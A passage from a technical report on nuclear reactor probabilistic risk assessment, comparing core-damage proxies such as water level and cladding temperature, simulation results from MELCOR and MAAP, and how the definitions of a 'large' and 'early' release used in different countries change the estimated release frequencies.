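| Water below two thirds of fuel height | 9 | 14 |
| Water below one third of fuel height | 9 | 10 |
| Cladding above 1,200 °F | 9 | 10 |
| Coolant leaving core above 1,200 °F | 8 | 10 |
| Cladding above 2,200 °F | 7 | 10 |
| Cladding above 3,000 °F | 7 | 10 |

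In one of the two at-power exceptions, the reactor shut down 11 seconds after it lost feedwater instead of about 40 seconds. The earlier shutdown avoided about 104 gigajoules of heat, as much as 20 minutes of decay heat at the rate the analysts calculated for 20 minutes after shutdown, and the cladding peaked at about 1,560 °F (850 °C). In the other exception, the analysts cut decay heat by a fifth, and the cladding stayed below about 1,280 °F (690 °C). The water fell below one third of the fuel's height in both, so an analyst using the traditional boiling-water proxy would have counted them as core damage.

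In the four shutdown exceptions, operators started emergency pumps within an hour. The water had fallen below two thirds of the fuel's height, but it never dropped to one third, and the cladding never reached 1,200 °F.

These counts show that the choice of proxy can matter, but not how often it does. The analysts chose the variants to explore uncertain assumptions, so two cases out of nine does not mean a probability of 22 percent. To get a frequency, PRA analysts would have to weight each variant by how likely it is.

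Corson, Helton and colleagues (2016) give a starker example in the Byron Unit 1 volume of *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria*. They simulated small pipe breaks with no feedwater, in which operators pumped water in and let it out through relief valves, and ran eight cases with different break sizes, pumps, valves and operator timing. The water dropped below the top of the fuel in all eight, but steam and the remaining water cooled the exposed fuel well enough that the hottest cladding reached only about 700 °F (370 °C), roughly 20 °C above its temperature in normal operation.

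In one of these cases, the water was still about two feet below the top of the fuel after 24 hours. The analysts extended the run to 48 hours, found that water covered the fuel again after about 34, and classed the outcome as stable. They then proposed relaxing the NRC model's success criterion for small breaks from two relief valves to one if a high-pressure charging pump was running. If the proxy for core damage had been water below the top of the fuel, all eight cases would have counted, including those with two valves open. A PRA using that proxy would have counted as core damage accidents in which the fuel hardly warmed.

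The 1,200 °F proxy can have a similar effect. Esmaili and colleagues simulated 15 breaks of about six inches or more at Surry. In the hottest case they counted as a success, the cladding reached 1,494 °F (812 °C), which is far below 2,200 °F but would count as core damage under the 1,200 °F proxy.

### Accidents that count under every temperature limit

The compendium also contains a test in which the temperature limit made almost no difference. The test modeled a loss of feedwater at Byron, followed by failure of the backup feedwater. As before, operators had to pump water in and let it out through relief valves. The analysts ran MELCOR 100 times with one relief valve available and 100 times with two. Each run used a different combination of uncertain inputs, including the reactor's power at the start, the time of shutdown, the pump's flow, the valves' size and how long operators took to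 act.

They also treated the definition of core damage as uncertain, drawing each run's temperature limit from a triangular distribution between 1,800 and 2,600 °F with its peak at 2,200 °F. They then repeated the count with fixed limits. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, did a similar analysis in 2011 with the MAAP code. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 that ended in core damage.

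| Cladding limit | MELCOR, one valve | MELCOR, two valves | MAAP, one valve | MAAP, two valves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 °F (own count) | 58 | 20 | not available | not available |
| 1,800 °F | 57 | 15 | 63 | 26 |
| 2,200 °F | 57 | 15 | 61 | 22 |
| 2,600 °F | 57 | 15 | 60 | 19 |

The NRC did not publish a count at 1,200 °F. The figures of 58 and 20 come from counting runs by the peak temperature the compendium lists for each.

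The MELCOR results are the same for limits from 1,800 to 2,600 °F because none of the 200 runs peaked between about 1,630 °F and 4,580 °F (2,527 °C). Most runs without core damage never got hotter than normal operation. In the runs with core damage, the runaway oxidation described earlier drove the temperature up to 4,580 °F, where the model treats the cladding as debris and stops tracking it.

A limit of 1,200 °F is below the empty range. With two valves, it adds five runs that peaked between about 1,260 and 1,420 °F and then cooled, which raises the estimated probability of core damage by a third, from 0.15 to 0.20. With one valve, it adds only one run, which peaked at about 1,630 °F. The range is not always empty. When the analysts repeated the one-valve calculation with a separate sample of 50 runs, 31 passed 1,800 °F and 30 passed 2,200 °F, so one run peaked between the two.

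The starting power level mattered much more than the limit. In the one-valve set, 57 of the 60 runs that began at full power had core damage, and none of the 40 that began at 80 or 50 percent power reached 1,800 °F. The estimate of 0.57 therefore depends heavily on another input, the 60 percent chance that the reactor is at full power when it loses feedwater.

The choice of limit had a larger effect with MAAP. With two valves, raising the limit from 1,800 to 2,600 °F reduced the count from 26 to 19, about a quarter. The two codes differed by about as much. At 2,200 °F with two valves, MAAP gave 22 and MELCOR gave 15.

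The NRC analysts called the agreement between the codes reasonable. That is fair for one valve, but with two valves the MAAP estimate is almost 50% higher than the MELCOR one. If the runs were simple random draws, a gap of seven in 100 could easily be chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the code, because EPRI modeled a generic plant with a different type of steam generator and a different water level for automatic shutdown.

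Corson and colleagues note that EPRI recommends a limit of 1,800 °F for MAAP. At each code's recommended limit, the two-valve counts would be 15 with MELCOR and 26 with MAAP.

### How timing becomes frequency

The choice of proxy also affects how much time there is to restore cooling. In many PRA sequences, cooling comes back only if someone repairs a pump or restores power before the proxy's limit is reached. An earlier deadline makes failure more likely and raises the core damage frequency.

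At Peach Bottom, cooling stops at 8 hours. The water drops below the top of the fuel at 9.6 hours and the cladding reaches 2,200 °F at 11.0 hours, so the repair crew has 1.6 hours under one definition and 3.0 hours under the other. Suppose that crews restore power at a constant average rate, with a mean repair time of 3 hours. This figure is invented. The probability that power is still out after *t* hours is then

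P(no repair by *t*) = e^(−*t*/3)

This gives 0.59 for a deadline of 1.6 hours and 0.37 for a deadline of 3.0 hours. If the plant reached the 8-hour point without power at a frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year, this sequence would contribute 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the CDF under the water-level proxy and 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ under the temperature proxy, a difference of about 60 percent. If the sequence made up a fifth of the plant's CDF under the temperature proxy and nothing else changed, switching to the water-level proxy would raise the total by about 12 percent.

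The ratio between the two results depends only on the gap between the proxies and the mean repair time:

ratio = e^(gap / mean repair time)

| Mean repair time | No repair before water drops below top of fuel | No repair before cladding reaches 2,200 °F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| 3 hours | 0.59 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| 10 hours | 0.85 | 0.74 | 1.15 |

The choice of proxy matters most when crews usually finish repairs quickly, because they can then complete many of the remaining repairs if the deadline is slightly later. It matters little when repairs take much longer than the gap between the two deadlines. At Peach Bottom, the core reaches 2,876 °F six minutes after it reaches 2,200 °F. By the same formula, with a mean repair time of 3 hours, moving the limit to the higher temperature would lower the sequence's frequency by only about 3 percent.

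In practice, a repair has to come slightly before the deadline, because water takes time to reach the core and cool it. The NRC analysts measured this delay for six power-loss cases at Peach Bottom and Byron. In five of them, restoring the pumps five to seven minutes before the cladding would have reached 2,200 °F prevented core damage. They recommend a margin of five to ten minutes, plus the time needed to line up valves and reset controls. In the Peach Bottom example, a five-minute margin raises the chance of failure from 0.37 to 0.38.

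In the sixth case, a shutdown accident at Byron, the pump had to be running again 119 minutes before the deadline. A relief valve stuck open at 14.0 hours and drained the pipe that supplies the pump. If the pump came back five minutes later, it ran for about an hour and then stopped again, which delayed core damage by 1.3 hours but did not prevent it. A repair deadline can therefore depend on an event long before the fuel overheats, and the choice of temperature limit would then barely affect the frequency.

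Under the 2,200 °F limit, a PRA would record no core damage in the Peach Bottom accident if the repair came at 10.9 hours. By then, however, the hottest cladding has already passed 1,652 °F, the temperature at which the model releases gas from the fuel, and the hydrogen has passed 1 percent of its maximum. Some fuel tubes would probably have burst, and the plant might never run again with that fuel.

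### What the NRC analysts recommend

The compendium recommends 2,200 °F for accidents at power, having found it neither too conservative nor too lenient. Esmaili and colleagues had already chosen the same temperature by a different method. They used the temperature at which oxidation speeds up, about 2,876 to 2,912 °F, as a reference point and measured how much earlier each proxy was reached. Their tests covered power losses and pipe breaks of several sizes at Surry and Peach Bottom.

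The 2,200 °F limit was always reached before the reference point, by a similar interval across accidents. Almost every other proxy was also met first. The exception was coolant leaving the core above 1,200 °F for 30 minutes. The ASME/ANS standard gives that proxy as an example for simplified codes, and the result does not show that it fails in that use, but it does show that copying a proxy from one code to another can allow rapid oxidation to begin before the accident counts as core damage.

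According to the compendium, some fuel may be damaged locally before the cladding reaches 2,200 °F, so an analyst who wants to count burst tubes needs a lower temperature limit.

For a reactor that is shut down, the analysts doubt that one proxy is enough. They suggest combining water below one third of the fuel's height, cladding above 2,200 °F and release of more than 3 percent of the cesium. If only one can be used, they treat the water level as a sign of approaching fuel damage and 2,200 °F as a sign of approaching significant damage. In their 14 shutdown cases, the water fell below one third in all ten that went on to overheat and in none of the four that recovered. The at-power cases did not divide this way, because two cores recovered after the water had fallen below one third.

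The shutdown advice has a thinner basis, a model of one pressurized-water reactor a day after shutdown with the vessel still closed. The analysts call the model a first attempt, and the pipe break they assumed may not be realistic because the model leaves out some valves that could stop the leak. They also say that someone whose spreadsheet tracks only water level cannot use a temperature limit, and they expect none of their results to apply to reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant.

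### Later studies and the 24-hour cutoff

The NRC kept the 2,200 °F limit in its later studies and used it to loosen some success criteria and tighten others. Based on the Surry runs, Esmaili and colleagues reduced the equipment that the models require early in a large pipe break from two tanks of pressurized water to one tank or one high-pressure pump. For some accidents at Byron that don't involve a pipe break, Corson and colleagues proposed to stop counting two open relief valves as sufficient when only the weaker type of high-pressure pump is running.

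Campbell, Dennis and colleagues (2020) extended the work to a boiling-water reactor in the Duane Arnold volume of the same series. In their simulations of lost grid power, portable pumps and other equipment that American plants bought after Fukushima prevented core damage in every case where the analysts assumed operators used them. Without that equipment, long-term cooling succeeded only if operators vented the containment early and the plant's main storage tank still held water.

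The Duane Arnold study also examined how long a simulation must run before an analyst can call the plant safe. Dennis, Campbell and Helton (2018), in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models*, explain that Level 1 PRAs have typically used 24 hours, unless core damage was imminent at that point. For the more demanding grades of PRA, the ASME/ANS standard requires further analysis if the plant is not stable by then. The analyst can extend the simulation, model more operator actions or assign the sequence to a damage category.

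In the Surry accident with one broken tube, the water did not reach the top of the fuel until 34.7 hours, so an analyst who stopped at 24 hours would count it as a success under all 13 proxies. In the variants with five broken tubes, the cladding passed 2,200 °F at about 23 hours, and the same analyst would count core damage. For these accidents, the time limit affects the result more than the proxy does. The NRC staff raised the same concern about a faulty relay found at Duane Arnold in 2015, which affected the water supply to two high-pressure pumps. The calculated risk was very low, but the staff asked whether accidents counted as successes at 24 hours would become core damage under a stricter end point.

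## How large a release must be to count

Analysts calculate a large release frequency by adding up the frequencies of the release categories above a certain size. That size is difficult to choose because estimated releases range from slight leaks through an intact containment to a large part of the core's iodine and cesium, and no physical change suggests a dividing line the way runaway oxidation does for core damage.

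Most definitions refer to iodine-131 or cesium-137. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days and can give people nearby a high dose soon after an accident. Cesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and can make land unsafe to live on for decades. Noble gases such as xenon escape almost completely if the containment fails, but they blow away without settling on the ground.

### Four kinds of definition

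Regulators and plant owners define a "large" release by the harm to people nearby, the share of the core's radioactive material that escapes, the activity released in becquerels, or a qualitative description of the consequences.

American regulators and the ASME/ANS standard define a large release as one that could cause early health effects, meaning radiation sickness or death soon after exposure. They do not specify how much radioactivity that takes, so analysts have to choose a threshold. A common choice, described in a 2013 EPRI guide, is more than 10 percent of the core's cesium iodide, the compound in which much of the iodine travels. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan (2022) quotes the guide in a review of American practice, which it carried out while revising its own Level 2 standard.

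The survey by Gordon and colleagues includes two definitions based on a share of the core inventory, the radioactive material in the core at shutdown. A Czech plant owner counts a release as large if it exceeds 1 percent of the cesium-137, and Swedish owners do so if it exceeds 0.1 percent of the inventory. The Swedish entry does not specify an isotope, but it presumably excludes noble gases, because almost any containment failure would release more than 0.1 percent of those.

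Finland, Japan, South Korea, Romania and Canada use a fixed activity as the threshold, 100 terabecquerels (TBq) of cesium-137. Romania also has a less strict frequency target for releases of 1,000 TBq of iodine-131. Siu and colleagues, drawing on a 2009 international survey, list a British definition of 10,000 TBq of iodine-131, 200 TBq of cesium-137 or 200 TBq of other isotopes.

Japan's regulator says it chose cesium-137 to prevent long evacuations. In its view, long-term evacuation is unlikely if less than 100 TBq of it escapes, even when the other isotopes are taken into account. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan points out that this limit is about contamination of the environment, while the American definition is about immediate harm to health.

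Hungary describes large releases in words, without an amount. France refers to "unacceptable consequences" without defining the term. Slovenia and Taiwan have frequency limits for releases whose size is undefined, and the survey gives no size for China, India, Mexico, Poland, Slovakia or Switzerland. Some of these countries may define a size in other documents.

In Canada, a release is large if it exceeds 100 TBq of cesium-137 or meets a second condition, which Gordon and colleagues give as requiring temporary evacuation in their table but as requiring long-term relocation in the note below it. The note is almost certainly right. Canada has a separate category of "small" releases, which require temporary evacuation or exceed 1,000 TBq of iodine-131, and it allows them ten times as often as large ones. If temporary evacuation were enough to make a release large, the higher frequency limit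 for small releases would have no purpose.

### The thresholds on one scale

Comparing these thresholds requires an estimate of how much cesium-137 a core contains. *Calculations in Support of a Potential Definition of Large Release* (Hanson, Davis and Mubayi, 1994) gives inventories of about 242 petabecquerels (PBq; 1 PBq is 1,000 TBq) for a pressurized-water reactor with a thermal power of 3,412 megawatts, and 335 PBq for a boiling-water reactor of 3,578 megawatts. The table assumes 250 PBq, about right for a large pressurized-water reactor.

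| Threshold | Used by | Cesium-137 released | Share of the core's cesium-137 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TBq of cesium-137 | Finland, Japan, South Korea, Romania, Canada | 100 TBq | 0.04% |
| 200 TBq of cesium-137 | United Kingdom, in the 2009 survey | 200 TBq | 0.08% |
| 0.1% of core inventory | Swedish plant owners | 250 TBq | 0.1% |
| 1% of cesium-137 | Czech plant owner | 2,500 TBq | 1% |
| 3% of iodine, cesium or tellurium | Some American studies | 7,500 TBq | 3% |
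| 10% of iodine | Common in American PRAs | 25,000 TBq | 10% |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that cesium escapes in the same proportion as iodine. On that assumption, the highest threshold is 250 times the lowest. In the boiling-water reactor, which contains more cesium, 100 TBq would be 0.03 percent of the inventory and 1 percent would be about 3,350 TBq.

The same pressurized-water reactor contains about 3,200 PBq of iodine-131, so 1,000 TBq is about 0.03 percent of it. If the same fraction of the iodine and the cesium escaped from this reactor, a release would reach Canada's thresholds for small and large releases at almost the same size. Canadian reactors contain less cesium-137 relative to their power because operators replace the fuel much sooner, so 100 TBq is a larger share of the cesium-137 in their cores.

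### How the threshold changes the frequency

The effect on LRF depends on how many release categories fall between two thresholds. Hanson and colleagues list simplified categories for several American plants, taken from earlier risk studies, and give each category's frequency and the share of each element released. The table below adds up the frequencies of the categories that meet each of four definitions, ignoring timing. The first row again assumes 250 PBq of cesium-137. Sequoyah is a pressurized-water reactor in Tennessee.

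| Definition of a large release | Surry, per year | Sequoyah, per year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 TBq of cesium-137 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| More than 1% of cesium | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| At least 3% of iodine, cesium or tellurium | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| At least 10% of iodine | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Raising the cesium threshold 25-fold, from 100 TBq to 1 percent of the core's cesium, doesn't change the frequency at either plant, because every category releases either less than 0.001 percent of the cesium or at least 3 percent. A 10 percent iodine threshold cuts Surry's frequency by more than half, because it excludes a category that releases 6 percent of the iodine.

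At Sequoyah, the frequency of large releases depends more on which element is used to define them than on the size threshold. In one release category, the containment fails about a day into the accident and releases 3.3 percent of the iodine but less than a thousandth of a percent of the cesium. Iodine can return to the air as a gas from water in the containment, while most of the cesium stays behind. This category has a frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so including it nearly triples the total. An American analyst would probably leave it out of LERF because the release comes so late.

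The lists for these two plants have only four and five release categories, which makes the results look more stable than they would in a full PRA. One Peach Bottom category releases 0.54 percent of the cesium, which would count as large under the 100 TBq definition but not under the 1 percent definition. A longer list would probably have more categories like this.

### Small and large reactors

A threshold set as a fixed share of the core's inventory rises with reactor size, while one set as a fixed activity stays the same. The table scales the pressurized-water reactor's cesium-137 inventory by power, which is a rough approximation because cesium-137 also builds up the longer fuel stays in the core.

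| Heat output | Cesium-137 in core | 100 TBq as a share of the core | 1% of the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,412 megawatts | 242 PBq | 0.04% | 2,420 TBq |
| 1,800 megawatts | 127 PBq | 0.08% | 1,270 TBq |
| 200 megawatts | 14 PBq | 0.7% | 140 TBq |

The 100 TBq threshold is about 17 times as large a share of the cesium in the smallest reactor as in the largest. Under the 1 percent definition, a release of 150 TBq from the smallest reactor would count as large, but a release of 2,000 TBq from the largest would not. For reactors below about 140 megawatts, 1 percent of the cesium in the core is less than 100 TBq, so the 1 percent definition is stricter.

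The danger to people living nearby depends more on the amount of radioactivity released than on the share of the reactor's radioactive material that escapes. Hanson and colleagues simulated two releases from a 3,800-megawatt reactor and estimated averages of 1.4 and 1.0 early deaths. For an 1,800-megawatt reactor releasing the same shares, the estimate fell to about 0.02 deaths in both cases. A fixed share is more useful for judging how well a plant contains its radioactive material, but it is a poor measure of danger to the public unless it is adjusted for reactor power.

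### The NRC's attempt to choose a size

In its August 1986 policy setting health objectives, the NRC also proposed for further study that the average frequency of a large release should be "less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year of reactor operation", but it did not define a large release.

In 1989 the NRC's staff suggested that any release with the potential to cause an early death outside the plant should count as large. Under this definition, the same release could count as large near a town but not in a desert. In June 1990 the commissioners who head the agency rejected the definition and asked for one that did not depend on the site.

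James Taylor, the NRC's executive director, offered two alternatives that December in *Formulation of a Large Release Definition and Supporting Rationale* (Taylor, 1990). The first defined a large release as any release from an accident with severe core damage, a breach of the reactor's cooling system, and early failure or significant bypass of the containment. This required no calculation of how much radioactivity escaped, but the staff would have had to decide what "early" was measured from, how much leakage amounted to failure, and whether a bypass was significant if the release passed through water that trapped much of it.

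A draft risk study of the Surry plant estimated the frequency of early containment failure at 3 in 10 million per year, well below the proposed limit, and the frequency of bypass at 5 in a million per year, well above it. Surry could therefore exceed the limit, depending on which bypasses counted, even though its estimated risk to the public was well within the NRC's health objectives.

Taylor preferred the second alternative, a fixed amount of radioactivity. The staff would calculate how much was needed to cause one or more early deaths at a representative site, then apply that amount everywhere. Designers would not have to do a Level 3 PRA, and the definition would work for plants without a conventional containment. If the staff expressed the amount as a share of the core, they would have to allow for differences in reactor power.

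Taylor also planned to examine the other damage such a release would do. Estimates for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania suggested that a release roughly large enough to cause an early death would also cause about a thousand later deaths, cost a billion dollars in measures outside the plant, and make ten square miles unusable for a long time. He expected the work to take six months.

### Many releases could cause one death

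Hanson and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory did the calculations for the NRC using MACCS, a computer code that follows radioactive material downwind and estimates doses and deaths. They assumed 1,000 people per square mile, a plant boundary 0.4 miles from the reactor, and weather chosen to give high estimates of harm. They then adjusted the timing, the reactor's power or the amounts released until the code predicted an average of about one early death.

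The table shows five of the releases they found. The first three come from the same 3,800-megawatt reactor, with everyone nearby sheltering indoors for 12 hours before leaving.

| What people nearby do | Release starts | Share of iodine released | Cesium-137 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter, then leave | 2 hours | 0.21% | 560 TBq |
| Shelter, then leave | 4 hours | 1.8% | 4,800 TBq |
| Shelter, then leave | 12 hours | 2.8% | 7,400 TBq |
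| Carry on as normal | about 6.5 hours | 3% | 1.6 TBq |
| 99.5% evacuate promptly | about 11 hours | 34% | 104,000 TBq |

All five releases cause about one death, although the first causes closer to 1.4. An earlier release can cause one death with less iodine and cesium, partly because short-lived isotopes have had less time to decay. Noble gases also matter more in the earliest release, where most of the dose to bone marrow comes directly from the passing cloud.

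The fourth release contains 3 percent of the core's iodine but almost no cesium. It could kill someone nearby if nobody evacuated, yet it is far below the 100 TBq threshold for cesium-137. A release of 100 TBq or somewhat more could force people to leave their homes for years without killing anyone soon afterward. A release can therefore be large by one definition and not by the other, even if one threshold looks stricter on a common scale.

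In the last row, everyone who evacuates survives, and the one expected death is among the 0.5 percent who stay. Only a very large release would cause that death. For two other releases with the same evacuation, the analysts had to assume reactors of 9,880 and 14,000 megawatts, far larger than any in operation. They noted that releases in this group were about as large as the one at Chernobyl in 1986, or larger.

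The number of deaths also depends heavily on how many people live nearby. In a separate calculation in which only iodine-131 escaped, and all of it left the core, the code predicted 12.3 deaths at 1,000 people per square mile and 0.14 at 10 people per square mile.

The relation between dose and death makes the results even more sensitive to the assumptions. The usual formula for the chance of early death is

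chance of death = 1 − e^(−*H*), with *H* = 0.693 × (*D*/*D*₅₀)^*β*

where *D* is the dose to an organ, *D*₅₀ is the dose that kills half the people who receive it, and *β* sets how steeply the risk rises. For bone marrow, the calculations used a *D*₅₀ of 350 rem, a unit of radiation dose, and assumed no deaths below 150 rem. If *β* is 5, a dose of 350 rem gives a 50 percent chance of death and a dose of 175 rem gives about 2 percent. This steep fall is why reducing the reactor's power by about half cut the expected deaths by a factor of 50 or more.

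### Why the NRC stopped

The definition based on one early death also conflicted with the NRC's existing policy. One of its health objectives limits the risk of early death for an average person living within a mile of the plant boundary to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. The large release guideline was meant to be a simpler way to meet that objective without making it stricter.

At the assumed site, about 5,650 people live within a mile of the boundary. If a large release kills one of them, the average person's chance of dying in it is about 1 in 5,650, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. If such releases happen once in a million years, the average risk is

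10⁻⁶ × 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year

This is less than 1/2,000 of the health objective. Hanson and colleagues also tried an extreme case with only 16 people at the plant boundary, one in each compass direction. One death among them is a 6 percent risk, but the guideline would still be about ten times as strict as the objective.

The frequency was as much of a problem as the definition. For the guideline to match the health objective exactly, a large release would have to kill half the people within a mile, because 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷. Any definition that included much less harmful releases would make the guideline stricter than the objective. Taylor had similarly written in 1990 that at a limit of 1 in 2 million per year, nearly any plausible definition would keep the average risk below the objective.

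*Definition of a Large Release for Use with the Safety Goal Policy*, a May 1992 letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, reported that the staff had found the conditions for the definition "impossible to satisfy". The definition was supposed to be simple, correspond to one death, and avoid creating a stricter policy. The panel agreed to a trial of the first of Taylor's two alternatives, the description in words.

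In a paper dated May 19, 1993, the staff recommended ending the work. They had concluded that any such guideline would be significantly more restrictive than the health objectives (NRC 1998). The commissioners agreed on June 10. The agency later adopted LERF as its substitute for the early-death objective (NRC 1997), but still did not specify how much radioactivity made a release "large".

### The 3 percent and 10 percent rules

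Analysts still needed a number. In 2011 two South Korean researchers, Kang and Jae, in *Determination of Large Early Release Frequency Used in PSA*, compared four candidate definitions of a large early release:

- any release that follows early containment failure or containment bypass;
- a release of at least 3 percent of the core's iodine, cesium or tellurium;
- a release of at least 10 percent of the iodine;
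- any release that would cause one or more early deaths off the site.

Analysts can apply the first three using Level 2 PRA results, but the fourth requires calculating consequences. The first can include releases too small to kill anyone, because some early containment failures let out little radioactivity. The 3 percent figure came from earlier calculations of when an early death could occur. Kang and Jae included 10 percent because several American plant owners had used it in their risk studies.

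They then used a later version of MACCS to estimate deaths for Uljin 3 and 4, two South Korean reactors whose risk study had 19 release categories. They varied the amounts of iodine and tellurium released and the evacuation delay. If evacuation started well before the release, the chance of early deaths fell sharply, whatever the size of the release.

Kang and Jae therefore repeat the conclusion that Hanson and colleagues had reached: no single release size corresponds to one early death, because many combinations of size, timing and emergency response give the same result. Their alternative is to calculate the risk for each plant:

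individual risk = sum over release categories of (frequency × early deaths within a mile) ÷ people within a mile

This method avoids the need for a threshold but requires site data and an estimate of deaths for each release category. Its developers hoped a simple relationship between dose and released iodine could replace a full Level 3 study. The method does not cover land contamination, the concern behind Japan's 100 TBq definition. South Korea's regulator now has a target for the frequency of releases of 100 TBq of cesium-137, as well as one for LERF.

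A 2004 NRC report on containment failure had already discussed three of the four definitions. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan quotes the report's explanation that 2.5 to 3 percent of the iodine or tellurium, released within about four hours, would cause one early death within a mile. The percentages match a case calculated by Hanson and colleagues in which the release starts after 4.8 hours and people shelter or evacuate slowly. They are a reasonable rule for a large reactor under those conditions but would overstate the danger from a much smaller one. The 10 percent figure came from separate calculations described in a memorandum for the advisory committee.

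In 2022 the draft commentary on the Japanese society's revised standard gave only the 10 percent threshold. A member of the public objected that 2.5 to 3 percent was also accepted and was closer to the releases at Fukushima, which a regulatory guide put at 2.78 percent of the iodine and 2.13 percent of the cesium. The society agreed to use the lower figure in its summary of American practice. Fukushima would not have counted as a large release under the 10 percent threshold. If a single core with 250 PBq of cesium-137 lost 2.13 percent of it, the release would be about 5,300 TBq, more than 50 times the Japanese regulator's threshold.

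## How early a release must be, and why some countries drop the word

People who have already left the area cannot get a fatal dose from a release, however large it is. LERF therefore has a time limit as well as a size threshold. Regulators and plant owners set the limit differently. Some leave it out and count every large release, which gives LRF instead.

### The American test

EPRI introduced the term "large early release frequency" in August 1995, in a guide for owners who wanted to use PRAs to support changes at their plants. Hossein Nourbakhsh reproduces the definition in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history written for the agency's advisory committee. EPRI counted an accident as a large early release if the containment failed no later than four hours after molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel, and the opening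 was big enough to empty the building's atmosphere within an hour. It also counted any core damage accident with an open containment bypass. In both cases the release had to be unscrubbed, meaning it did not pass through water or sprays that would trap much of the radioactivity.

Analysts could apply this definition with Level 2 results alone, because they needed to know when the vessel and the containment failed but nothing about the people living nearby.

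The NRC took a different approach in its June 1997 draft of Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers the use of PRA in decisions about changes to a plant's licensing basis. The staff defined a large early release as a significant, unmitigated release "before effective evacuation of the close-in population", so that people could suffer prompt health effects. Regulatory Guide 1.200, which covers the quality of PRAs and endorses the ASME/ANS standard for calculating CDF and LERF, has a similar test. It counts a release as early if it happens before off-site emergency response and protective actions take effect. The glossary of flexRISK, an Austrian research project on the risks of reactor accidents in Europe, uses the same test.

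None of these definitions gives a number of hours. That suits the purpose of the metric, because early deaths depend on whether people have left before the release arrives. A release four hours after core damage can therefore be early at one plant and not at another.

"Protective actions" is also open to interpretation. Staying indoors is a protective action, but it only reduces the dose. In the calculations by Hanson and colleagues, some releases caused one death even though everyone nearby sheltered for 12 hours before leaving. An analyst who treats sheltering as effective protection will classify fewer releases as early than one who counts only completed evacuation.

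### Clocks with different starting points

Other organizations do give a number of hours. In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, a Czech plant owner counts a release as early up to 10 hours after fuel damage, while Finland's regulator uses about 4 to 5 hours after the initiating event.

Finland does not use this limit in its main release frequency, which covers every release above 100 TBq of cesium-137 regardless of timing. The limit is part of a separate requirement that plants "practically eliminate" early releases that would force the authorities to protect the public. Regulators use that phrase for events that a design makes physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. The early releases that this requirement covers are typically too small to count as large.

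India, Mexico, Poland, Slovakia, South Korea and Switzerland also have targets for LERF, but the survey gives no time limit for any of them. The Swiss entry gives only a target frequency, so anyone comparing a Swiss LERF with a Czech one would first have to find the time limit in the Swiss rules.

| Definition | Clock starts at | Release is early if it comes |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI 1995, containment failure | Breach of the reactor vessel | Before the breach or within 4 hours after it |
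| EPRI 1995, containment bypass | No clock | At any time |
| Czech plant owner | Fuel damage | Within 10 hours |
| Finnish regulator | Initiating event | Within about 4 to 5 hours |
| NRC | No fixed clock | Before people nearby have effectively evacuated |

The point from which the hours are counted can matter more than the number of hours. In the simulated loss of power at Peach Bottom, the cladding passed 2,200 °F after 11 hours. If the containment failed three hours later, 14 hours after the power went out, the release would be early under the Czech definition, with seven hours to spare. It would also be early under EPRI's, because the vessel cannot have failed more than three hours before the containment did. Under the Finnish definition, it would be about nine hours too late.

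Under the American test, whether a release is early depends on when officials order people to leave. If an evacuation takes six hours and the order comes four hours after the power loss, everyone is gone by hour 10, and a release at hour 14 is not early. If the order comes at hour 10, some people are still on the road at hour 14, and the same release is early.

If the time limit for an early release starts at the initiating event, it can expire before a slow accident damages the core. In the Surry simulation of a single broken steam generator tube, the cladding took almost 38 hours to reach 2,200 °F. No release from that accident could be early under Finland's definition, but under the Czech definition a release could be early until about hour 48.

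If a release must occur within 10 hours of fuel damage to count as early, neither of the Fukushima releases would qualify, although the one from Unit 1 came close, at about 11 hours.

### One plant, three frequencies

A hypothetical plant illustrates the effect on the reported figure. It has a CDF of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year, 250 PBq of cesium-137 in its core, and five release categories in its Level 2 analysis. Times are measured from core damage.

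| Release category | Frequency, per year | Time of release | Cesium-137 released | Share of core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment stays intact | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | Slight leakage only | 1 TBq | 0.0004% |
| Operators vent through a filter | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | Late | 50 TBq | 0.02% |
| Containment fails late | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 40 hours | 1,250 TBq | 0.5% |
| Containment fails early | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 hours | 12,500 TBq | 5% |
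| Containment bypass | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 hours | 5,000 TBq | 2% |

For the American test, suppose that everyone nearby has left within six hours of core damage and that only the 3-hour and 8-hour releases are big enough to kill people still there.

| What the analyst counts | Categories included | Frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 TBq of cesium-137, at any time | 3, 8 and 40 hours | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
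| More than 1% of the cesium-137, within 10 hours | 3 and 8 hours | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A release that could kill, before a 6-hour evacuation ends | 3 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first figure is 12 times the last, and all three are correct. The first two use different criteria for both size and time, and either difference alone would explain the gap. The release at 40 hours is below 1 percent of the core's cesium and outside the 10-hour limit, so changing only one criterion would still exclude it. Someone who saw only the two totals could not tell which criterion caused the gap.

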